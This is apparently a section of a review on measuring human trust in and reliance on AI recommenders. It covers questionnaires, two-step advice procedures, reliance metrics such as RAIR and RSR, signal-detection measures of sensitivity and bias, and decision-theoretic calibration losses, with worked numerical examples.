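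Luck also affects trust ratings. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory test with an automated aid and rated their trust after each round. Outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and a contrast effect (judging something by comparison with something else) influenced how they adjusted their trust. A searcher who has just been injured may therefore lower her rating even if the advice was sensible given the scan. This should average out over many buildings, but it makes any single change in the slider hard to interpret.

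A slider and a questionnaire may rank two partners differently. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people who thought their partner was human gave higher slider ratings of trust during the task than people who thought it was a robot (3.66 against 3.30). On the MDMT questionnaire, the robot scored higher (3.87 against 3.31). Each group had only 33 or 34 people, and both differences are slightly less than two standard errors, so the reversal could be chance. It is still a good reason not to assume that a slider measures the same thing as the MDMT.

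Asking people about trust so often might change how they behave. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) discusses the question-behaviour effect, in which answering a questionnaire influences what people do next, possibly including how much they depend on an AI. Malle and Ullman worry that people who keep filling in the same 20 items will stop thinking about them, so they recommend a ten-item version for repeated use.

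Bhat and colleagues' participants used the slider to rate their trust 120 times over three missions. They did this equally often for each recommender, so the repeated rating alone can't explain why they trusted one more than another. It may still have made them more critical of the advice than ordinary users would be. A control group that never rated its trust would show whether it did.

### Questionnaires and trust games

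Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested how well three common methods detect changes in trust: single questions, full questionnaires and trust games. In their online experiment, 228 people made stock-market investments with a simulated AI. In the classic trust game, which comes from economics, a player decides how much money to send to a partner, the sum grows on the way, and the partner decides how much to send back. Sending more means risking more, so researchers treat the amount sent as a sign of trust.

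Only the questionnaires detected changes in trust. The trust games tracked changes in reliance, which makes sense because sending money is a choice, and the amount depends on a person's appetite for risk and the return she expects as well as her attitude to the partner. A researcher who called the amount sent "trust" would be measuring what Raees and Papangelis call demonstrated trust.

The failure of the single questions is more awkward, because so many studies of adaptive recommenders depend on sliders. Noise is one likely reason. If each answer is off by about one point at random, the average of 12 answers is off by only about 0.3, so a change of half a point is much easier to detect. (This assumes that the errors are independent, which they rarely are.)

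But sliders detected changes in trust in other experiments, including those by Guo and Yang and by Bhat and colleagues. Perhaps a long series of ratings makes up for the noise in each one, or perhaps trust changed more in those tasks. Wettstein and colleagues' result comes from one task, so it seems too early to stop using sliders. A short questionnaire at a few points in the mission would be an easy precaution.

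### Whether distrust is a separate dimension

Seven statements in the Jian scale express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, and treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores on the distrust statements and average all 12.

Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust are separate dimensions with 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot answering simple factual questions and one of a self-driving car. The AI worked in one video and failed in the other. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, well short of the −1 expected of perfect opposites. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with one, but it still didn't fit well by one common index (an RMSEA of 0.103, where the target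 is below 0.06). *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports a correlation of −0.79 between separate trust and distrust items about health advice.

If trust and distrust are separate dimensions, a single score can hide the difference between a user with no experience and one with mixed experience. Someone who has never used a recommender might answer "not at all" to all 12 statements because she has no grounds for either trust or distrust. Reversing the distrust items gives her an overall score of 3.5 out of 7. Another user has found the advice excellent in some buildings and dangerous in others, and may know exactly when to be careful. He averages 4 for trust and 5.2 for distrust, which also gives an overall score of 3.5.

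The split could also be an artefact of the wording. All the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread or skim negative statements, which can make these items look like a separate dimension. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. McGrath and colleagues found the same split and the same possible artefact, and kept the overall score. Researchers could test for the artefact by adding negatively worded trust statements, such as "I have little confidence in the system", and seeing whether the answers group with trust or with distrust. Meanwhile, they can report both scores with little extra effort.

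### Flattering scales and likeable recommenders

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings. This matters little when comparing an adaptive recommender with a fixed one, because if the scale adds half a point to everyone's score, the gap stays the same unless scores reach the top of the scale. The skew matters more when a researcher wants to know whether trust is too high, because the extra half point will look like overtrust.

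Trust scores can also reflect how much the user likes the system, because some questionnaires include items related to liking. The scale by Madsen and Gregor includes items on whether the user likes making decisions with the system and whether it suits her decision-making style. A recommender that adapts to her should score well on the second item almost by definition, so a higher total might mean only that she noticed the fit. A questionnaire by Schaefer includes items on how often a robot will be friendly and pleasant, although its shorter version drops both.

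Even a scale without such items can pick up mood. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, people who felt more positive after a video also reported more trust (r = 0.41). That may be reasonable, since watching a car nearly hit a pedestrian is both unpleasant and informative. Picking up mood is more of a problem with sycophantic assistants, since Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that people can like an assistant without thinking its advice is better.

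A simple remedy is to measure liking as well. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* describes an experiment that measured liking with separate questions, such as whether people wished the robot wasn't around. If adaptation raises ratings of liking and benevolence but doesn't change ratings of competence, users probably like the recommender more without thinking its advice is any better. Adjusting trust scores for liking is riskier, because good advice is one reason people come to like a recommender, so the adjustment would remove part of adaptation's effect on trust.

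### What answers can show about an adaptive recommender

If researchers randomly assign people to adaptive or fixed recommenders and the adaptive group reports more trust, adaptation has changed what people say about the recommender, and probably their attitude too. Repeated ratings can show when the change began, and separate scales can suggest whether users were responding to competence, predictability or apparent goodwill. Behaviour alone would reveal little of this, because users who follow recommendations without trusting them can act just like users who do trust them.

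However, users can report only what they have noticed. A searcher may rate a recommender highly for integrity whether it has learned her priorities or only which phrases she likes. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone might highly trust a system that aligns with them without properly assessing its advice. The searcher's rating would accurately report her trust, but a researcher could not tell from it whether the recommender deserved that trust.

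A user also can't reliably say how much the advice influenced her. An adaptive recommender will often suggest what she was about to do anyway, and she may later remember relying on the suggestion. Her trust score isn't a reliable measure of influence either, since the replies that Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted less influenced them just as much as the others. To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it.

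## Measuring reliance from choices

The simplest way to find out what someone would have decided without advice is to ask her before she sees it. Many experiments skip this and use a one-step procedure, in which the person sees the problem and the recommendation together and chooses once. In a two-step procedure, she chooses, sees the recommendation, and then keeps or changes her answer.

The two-step procedure comes from psychology research on "judge-advisor systems", in which a judge receives advice from an advisor but makes the final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is a typical recent example with AI advice. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction and explanation, and had to identify the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and rated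 their confidence again.

Bhat and colleagues used a one-step procedure in their search experiments, so their agreement counts can't show how often participants would have made the same choice anyway.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's advice. In 50 of them, her first answer matches the advice. Both are right in 40 of these and wrong in 10, and she keeps her answer every time. In another 30, only the AI is right, and she switches to its answer in 24. In the last 20, only she is right, and she keeps her answer in 8. Overall, her first answers were right 60 times and the AI's advice was right 70 times.

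| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final choices that match the advice / all choices | 86/100 = 0.86 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice / initial disagreements | 36/50 = 0.72 |
| Over-reliance | Incorrect recommendations followed / incorrect recommendations | 22/30 = 0.73 |
| Under-reliance | Correct recommendations rejected / correct recommendations | 6/70 = 0.09 |
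| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to correct advice / cases where only the AI was right at first | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct first choices kept / cases where only the user was right at first | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Accuracy | Correct final choices / all choices | 72/100 = 0.72 |

She ends up agreeing with the AI 86 times, but in 50 of those cases she had given the same answer before seeing the advice. The advice can account for at most the other 36. She might have changed some of those answers without it, and a control group that answered twice with no advice would show how often people do that.

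Her accuracy of 72% is 12 points better than her first choices, because she corrected 24 mistakes and made 12 new ones. But accuracy gives little information about how she used the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that it is the sum of two quantities:

accuracy = correct recommendations followed + incorrect recommendations overridden

with both expressed as shares of all decisions. For this user, that is 64% + 8%. Another user could reach the same 72% by following 55 correct recommendations and overriding 17 incorrect ones. She would agree with the AI only 68 times.

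### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) to measure how well people respond to advice they initially disagree with. RAIR is the share of useful corrections that people accept, and RSR is the share of misleading advice that they reject. Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal.

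Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the AI confirms the user's first choice. If the first choice, the advice and the final choice are all the same, researchers cannot observe whether the user relied on the AI or on herself. If she abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration rather than reliance.

RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based only on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow advice, including bad advice.

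A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise without users getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because following more advice will usually raise the score when most of it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that participants had become better at telling the two apart. They overrode 40.0% of incorrect recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

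A low RSR isn't always the user's fault, either. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern people can learn, from random errors. Suppose nothing in the worked example helps the user tell the 20 cases where only she is right from the 30 where only the AI is. Her best policy is to switch every time, which gives her a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, although she is using the advice as well as anyone could.

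RSR can also be imprecise because it uses only part of the data. With 8 successes in 20 cases, for example, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. A recommender that learns the user's preferences well will have fewer disagreements with the user, which makes both measures less precise.

Studies define "over-reliance" differently, so two of them could report very different rates for identical behaviour. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term only for cases in which the user gives up a correct answer for incorrect advice. The example has 12 of these, which is 60% of the cases where only she was right. Raees and Papangelis divide the same 12 cases by all initial disagreements, which gives 24%. The table's definition also includes the 10 mistakes that she and the AI shared from the start, which gives 73%.

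### Advice in numbers

When the advice is a number, a user can move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the searcher first puts the chance of a threat at 30%, the recommender's estimate is 70%, and she settles on 50%, the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it fully. Some versions use absolute values, which make a move away from the advice look like a move towards it. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review has the fraction upside down, so someone who ignored the advice would get an infinite score.

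*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, found that people moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's, a weight of about 0.5, and that time pressure seemed to strengthen the AI's influence. A weight of 0.5 is best if both estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, but it is too low if the AI is much more accurate.

The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the first estimate. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that people often discount advice more when it is farther from their own judgement, but also a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates despite strong disagreement. When the advice is very close to the first estimate, small changes produce extreme scores. Someone who starts at 68, receives advice of 70 and settles on 60 has a weight of −4. If the advice equals the first estimate,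 the weight is undefined.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty used a two-step procedure, at least in part. The most common measure was accuracy (16 studies), followed by over-reliance (13), RAIR (10) and RSR (9). Under-reliance, agreement and switching appeared in eight studies each.

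The review divides the studies into three views of appropriate reliance: traditional (10 studies), appropriateness (10) and dominance (2). The table shows how each view classifies the 100 decisions in the example.

| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Excluded | Detrimental reliance |
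| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Excluded | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
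| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Excluded | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 40 | Appropriate reliance | Excluded | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view uses only the advice and the final choice, so researchers can apply it to one-step data. But it treats 10 mistakes the user had already made as caused by the advice, and it counts 40 cases as appropriate reliance even though she may have ignored the AI in them.

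The appropriateness view, which uses RAIR and RSR, avoids both problems by leaving out half of the decisions. The omitted decisions include those where the AI confirms a user's mistake, which can do harm if the user becomes more confident or stops checking. It is also difficult to compare users, because each user's scores come from a different set of cases. An expert's first choices are wrong mainly on hard problems, so her RAIR mainly measures how she handles those, while a novice's RAIR also covers many easy problems.

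In the dominance view, researchers assess whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms their decisions. This view keeps all eight patterns, but its vocabulary is confusing because "over-reliance" includes giving way to correct advice and so can be beneficial.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, define several measures in this tradition, including

dominance strength = changed choices / recommendations

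dominance orientation = (changes for the better − changes for the worse) / changed choices

In the example, the strength is 36/100 = 0.36 and the orientation is (24 − 12)/36 = 0.33. Someone who switched at random would also have a positive orientation, 0.2 on average, because the AI is right in 30 of the 50 disagreements. Orientation therefore depends on both the user's judgement and the AI's accuracy, so a positive value alone is not evidence of good judgement.

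Campagner and colleagues also use changes in confidence to look for influence when the choice stays the same. They count a change as beneficial if a user becomes more confident after the AI confirms her correct answer, or less confident in an answer that both she and the AI got wrong.

They applied their measures to four studies of medical diagnosis, two of which show why agreement is a poor measure of influence. Radiologists' final readings of knee scans matched the AI's 71% of the time, and orthopaedists' final readings of spinal X-rays matched 72%. But the radiologists had changed only 6% of their answers after seeing the advice, while the orthopaedists had changed 24%. Agreement beyond what chance would produce rose by 0.27 among the orthopaedists and hardly changed among the radiologists. Only seven orthopaedists took part, with 12 images each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

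### Whether choosing first changes the final choice

A two-step procedure might change the behaviour it measures. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, which would make the advice seem less influential than it usually is. Some designers want this effect because someone who has already thought about the problem may be harder to mislead.

Earlier experiments gave some support to that hope. Buçinca and colleagues found that people over-relied on AI less with a two-step procedure than with a one-step procedure that included explanations. In another study, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they made their own judgement first.

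Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared the two procedures directly and found no evidence that choosing first reduces over-reliance. They analysed data from 298 people who imagined working in a university's student support office. Each person read 15 students' records and predicted who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI gave incorrect advice on four of the 15. The researchers randomly assigned people to the one-step or two-step procedure, with or without explanations.

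People in the two-step groups accepted incorrect advice *more* often (β = 0.46, p = 0.001). Assuming the usual coding, their odds of accepting it were about 1.6 times as high. Their overall agreement with the AI was also slightly higher, but not quite significantly so (p = 0.06).

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. Alternatively, being asked the same question again may have made people think they ought to reconsider. The result also depends on only four incorrect recommendations, the same for everyone, and the decisions had no real consequences. The result is good evidence against assuming that making a first choice protects people from bad advice, but weaker evidence that it generally makes them more vulnerable.

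The procedure also changed the apparent effect of explanations on trust. In the two-step groups, people who saw explanations reported slightly more trust than those who didn't (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5). In the one-step groups, they reported slightly less (3.09 against 3.25). Researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions depending on which procedure they used.

Reported trust was a poor guide to both agreement and switching, with a correlation of only 0.25 with each. Agreement was also a poor guide to the AI's influence. Participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, but those in the two-step groups switched to its advice in only 35% of the cases where they initially disagreed. If the two-step groups also agreed in about 73% of cases, roughly 59% of their first choices already matched the advice, which accounts for about four-fifths of their agreement.

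Making an initial choice probably changes later behaviour, at least in some tasks, and the direction of the change may vary. Many real decisions don't include this step. A shopper rarely writes down which camera she would buy before she sees the recommendations, so a RAIR of 0.8 measured among people who have just committed to an answer may not apply to her.

Researchers could check by adding a one-step group and a group that gets no advice. The difference in how often these two groups pick the recommended option would show the advice's average effect without asking anyone to choose twice. It would not show which individual choices the advice had changed.

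### Delegating before seeing the answer

People can also rely on an AI by letting it act before they know what it will do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both this kind of delegation and ordinary advice. In a trivia tournament, 23 experienced players worked in teams with AIs drawn from a pool of 16.

On some questions, any player or AI could interrupt to answer, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI to stop it from answering on its own for the rest of the game. On other questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then gave the team's final answer. A muted AI still made suggestions on these questions, so a team could still use its advice. A single reliance score would combine the decision to let an AI answer on its own with the decision to use its advice.

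Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened if teams had muted their AIs at other times. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The best moment is a demanding standard, because a team would have to know in advance which questions the AI would get wrong.

Teams used the suggestions well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When their first answer was right, they switched to an incorrect suggestion only 1.7% of the time, compared with 20% in the worked example. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where one could have helped.

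But when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of failing to adopt a correct suggestion rose to 64.5%. Confirmation can strongly affect people's choices. In an experiment with only one AI, RAIR would exclude these confirmed mistakes.

When the team had no first answer or wasn't confident in it, which was about half of the cases, it adopted an AI's suggestion 96.3% of the time. Replacing a guess with a suggestion is different from abandoning a considered judgement, but RAIR counts both as switches. This is a good reason to record confidence along with the first choice.

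### Measures from interaction logs

When people use a recommender outside an experiment, its logs may be the only evidence of how they rely on it. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes measures that researchers can calculate from such logs. The table applies several of them to the worked example.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept-on-wrong | Incorrect recommendations followed, as a share of incorrect recommendations | 73% |
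| Changed-to-wrong | Correct first choices changed to incorrect ones, as a share of all decisions | 12% |
| Missed help | Wrong first choices kept despite correct advice, as a share of all decisions | 6% |
| Reliance slope | Share of correct recommendations followed, minus share of incorrect ones followed | 0.91 − 0.73 = 0.18 |
| Intervention latency | Average time between seeing the advice and accepting or overriding it | Needs timestamps |

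A higher reliance slope is supposed to mean that the user responds better to whether the AI is correct. But a user who made the same first choices but never looked at the advice would agree with 40 of the 70 correct recommendations and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones. Her slope would be 0.57 − 0.33 = 0.24, higher than that of the user who considered the advice, because the slope partly measures what people already know. Calculating the slope only from initial disagreements would remove this problem, giving 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the user who considered the advice and 0 for the one who ignored it. Signal detection theory offers other ways to measure how well users distinguish correct from incorrect recommendations.

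Intervention latency is also ambiguous. A long pause could mean that the user is checking the advice carefully, or that her phone rang.

Logs can show how reliance develops over time. Lee suggests comparing the reliance slope between sessions, and checking whether people who have seen the AI fail are more careful only in that case or in later ones too. This would be especially useful for an adaptive recommender, whose advice should improve as it learns. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies have examined reliance while a system's performance is changing.

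Ordinary logs rarely record what the user would have chosen before seeing the advice, and the correct answer may arrive late or never. Lee suggests checking a sample of cases, or using indirect signs such as how often users disagree with the AI or refer a case to someone else. These signs are easier to collect, but they don't show whether the advice a user rejected was good or bad.

A correct answer is also harder to define for recommenders that learn preferences. In the search task, advice is correct if it suits the searcher's own weights on health and time. If researchers estimate those weights from her choices and then judge the same choices by them, they will tend to find that she chose well, because the weights were fitted to make those choices look reasonable. They could avoid this by asking for her weights beforehand, or by estimating them from a separate set of choices made without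 advice.

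## Scoring whether trust is calibrated

Researchers can score calibration for the system as a whole, by testing whether people trust better recommenders more, and by the right amount. They can also score it case by case, which tests discrimination, meaning whether users can tell good recommendations from bad ones. A user can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

### What calibration studies test

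*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust. It excludes studies that tried to raise trust without relating it to what the system could do.

The most common test in these papers measures trust in the system as a whole. Researchers give people systems of different reliability and treat trust as calibrated if people trust the more reliable ones more. People who rate their trust in a 60% reliable system at 85 out of 100, and in a 90% reliable system at 95, pass this test, although they may trust the first system far too much. It is hard to say by how much, because a rating of 85 isn't a prediction that 85% of the advice will be right. Wischnewski and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such relative comparisons.

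Other researchers correlate trust with reliability to measure whether the two rise and fall together. But someone whose trust changes a lot after small changes in reliability could also get a high correlation.

In 18 of the papers, researchers compared people's behaviour with the ideal. In one experiment, people looking for dangerous vehicles could check images themselves or leave them to an automated aid. The researchers worked out how many images it made sense to hand over, given the aid's reliability, so they could identify both over-reliance and under-reliance. But the number of images handed over doesn't show whether people handed over the right ones, so probably no more than a fifth of the papers tested whether people distinguished between individual cases.

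The studies of whole systems found that people generally trust a system more when it is more reliable. Some also found that people trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little. In one study, people judged a system that had dropped from perfect reliability to 80% as less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout, and they were slow to credit improvements. If this applies to recommenders that learn preferences, users' trust may rise more slowly than the quality of the advice.

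### Three users of one recommender

Suppose a recommender advises on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 70 of them. Three new users, Ana, Ben and Cem, each decide whether to follow its advice on each question. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects incorrect advice always answers correctly.

| | Ana | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed (of 70) | 63 | 63 | 49 |
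| Incorrect recommendations followed (of 30) | 27 | 9 | 21 |
| Share of all recommendations followed | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 66% | 84% | 58% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.28 | −0.38 | −0.52 |

Cem is like the searcher who picked 70 of 100 recommendations at random. His following rate matches the recommender's reliability exactly, but he is the least accurate of the three.

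The last two rows come from signal detection theory. Applied here, it assumes that each recommendation gives the user an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that she follows it if the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity is the distance between her average impressions of correct and incorrect advice, measured in standard deviations. Response bias measures how strong an impression she needs to follow advice. It is negative if she tends to follow advice, positive if she tends to reject it, and zero if her threshold is midway between the two averages.

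d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct recommendations that a user follows, and F is the share of incorrect recommendations that she follows. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The formulas assume that her impressions vary equally for correct and incorrect advice. Ben's H is 0.9 and his F is 0.3, so his d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.3) = 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.8. Ana and Cem each have an H equal to their F, so d′ is 0 for both.

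The best threshold depends on sensitivity. If all errors are equally bad, it is c = ln(30/70) / d′. For Ben this is −0.47, close to his actual threshold, and at that threshold he would follow about 74% of the advice. Someone with no sensitivity should follow all of it, since the recommender is right more often than not. Following 70% would be ideal only for someone who could always tell correct advice from incorrect.

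These estimates can be imprecise. With only 30 incorrect recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for Ben's d′ runs from roughly 1.2 to 2.4. Like the reliance slope, sensitivity partly measures what people already know.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give a definition that puts both levels on one scale. They call a predictor calibrated, relative to some way of grouping cases, if its stated probability for each case equals the true average for that case's group. The same idea can describe a user's expectations:

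expected chance that the advice is right = P(advice is right | group the case belongs to)

At the coarse end of the scale, all cases form one group, and a calibrated user gives the recommender a 70% chance of being right every time. Suppose the recommender is right in 54 of 60 daytime cases and 16 of 40 night-time cases. A user who expects it to be right 90% of the time by day and 40% by night is calibrated more finely. If she follows its advice by day and rejects it by night, she gets 54 + 24 = 78 answers right. At the fine end, every case is its own group.

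### How well people judge opposing advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They estimated H and F only for cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, so H equals RAIR and F equals 1 − RSR.

People adopted opposing advice in 34% of the cases where it was correct and 20% of those where it was incorrect. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, which means they were reluctant to take advice. The AI disagreed with people in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At these rates, people would end up right in 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements, compared with 21 if they had always followed the AI's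 advice.

The cause of the poor results differed between datasets. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time, so they could have gained a lot by taking more of its advice. With book reviews, both were right more than 80% of the time and people's response bias was already close to neutral, so they could do much better only by improving their sensitivity. Explanations from the AI didn't consistently raise sensitivity.

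Benk and Miller (2026) used the same formulas in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* to study how advice affects the amount of evidence people require. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. H was the share of real themes that people accepted, and F was the share of false themes they accepted. People who received AI recommendations accepted themes on less evidence than people without AI, with thresholds lower by 0.19 to 0.34. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly. People who could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those without AI.

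Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because neither accuracy nor agreement would reveal it. The baseline threshold was very cautious, though, at about 1.16, so lowering it might be an improvement in some tasks, such as screening for a treatable disease. In forensic analysis it would be a serious problem, because more innocent people would be accused.

A user's discrimination also depends on the information the AI gives her. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An AI that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is calibrated overall, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust.

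*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, shows that accurate confidence labels can help people use AI advice. In the experiment, 184 people were given 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the advice's correctness (high when right, low when wrong), but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. The researchers chose the labels knowing the answers, so real confidence scores would probably help less.

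### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much payoff the user loses from low sensitivity and how much from response bias. Scores for sensitivity and response bias don't show these losses.

Their framework assumes that a person forms her own answer, looks at the AI's answer and then picks one of the two. It also assumes that researchers know what each result is worth, and can estimate how often each answer is right in each kind of case. They then calculate four payoffs:

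- R₀, the baseline, is the payoff from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is higher.
- R, the benchmark, is the payoff from picking the better bet in every case, given everything the person could know about it.
- Rₘ is the highest payoff available to someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as the user does.
- B is the user's actual payoff.

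The two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

The user in the earlier example made 100 decisions, each once before and once after seeing the AI's advice. She and the AI initially agreed in 50 cases and were right in 40 of them. In the other 50, the AI was right in 30 and she was right in 20. She switched to the AI's answer 36 times and finished with 72 correct answers. Suppose she could have recognised two kinds of disagreement, one with 30 cases where the AI was right 27 times and one with 20 cases where she was right 17 times.

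Always following the AI gives the baseline score of 70. Following it only in the first kind of case, which makes up 30 of the 50 disagreements, gives the benchmark score of 40 + 27 + 17 = 84. She followed it in 36 disagreements. The best way to follow it 36 times is to include all 30 cases of the first kind and six of the second, for an expected score of 79.8. Her reliance loss, from switching too often, is therefore 4.2/14 = 0.30, and her discrimination loss, from switching in the wrong cases, is larger, at 7.8/14 = 0.56.

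In this framework, over-reliance means following the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the benchmark does. Following an incorrect recommendation doesn't count against the user if it was the better bet at the time. This definition resolves an apparent contradiction in earlier studies. Teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggested that people relied on it too little, yet most of their errors came from accepting its bad advice.

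Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, including one on fake hotel reviews. In that experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfectly rational user would have gained little by also using their own judgement, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can achieve more together than separately. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review did, and a similar reliance loss.

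In another experiment, people answered questions from a law-school admission test. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but remained far below the benchmark. They followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from failing to discriminate between cases where they should follow the AI and cases where they shouldn't, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem.

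In the last experiment, people predicted rearrests. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, than those who saw it straight away. Spillner and colleagues more recently found that choosing first increased the acceptance of incorrect advice, so the lower reliance loss may not carry over to other tasks.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If researchers treat each case as unique, the benchmark can include answers that no real person could have worked out, and some unavoidable errors will look like poor discrimination. Grouping similar cases avoids this but may hide useful differences. Guo and colleagues mainly treated cases as unique, and reached the same conclusions when they grouped them.

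### Counting the reward lost

Henrique and Santos propose a simpler measure. For a series of decisions, their trust calibration distance is

T = |G − g|

where G is the total reward that the best possible decisions would have earned, and g is the reward that the team of person and AI did earn. They interpret T as the reward lost through miscalibrated trust. This treats following an opinion as trusting it, and assumes that the team makes a poor decision only when it trusts an opinion it shouldn't.

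With one point for each correct answer, T is the number of errors, which is 34 for Ana, 16 for Ben and 42 for Cem. The ranking is sensible, but T doesn't show that Ana followed nearly everything while Cem chose at random. It can also include errors that have little to do with trust. The user in the previous example made 28 errors, and in 10 of them she and the AI had both started with the wrong answer, so choosing better between their answers wouldn't have helped.

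To reduce T, Henrique and Santos use their contextual bandit, which estimates the best answer before each decision. In one version, it picks the answer with the highest

score = predicted reward + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus makes the algorithm try answers it knows little about, and the algorithm updates its predictions after each reward. Learning this way requires prompt and accurate feedback, which is often missing outside experiments.

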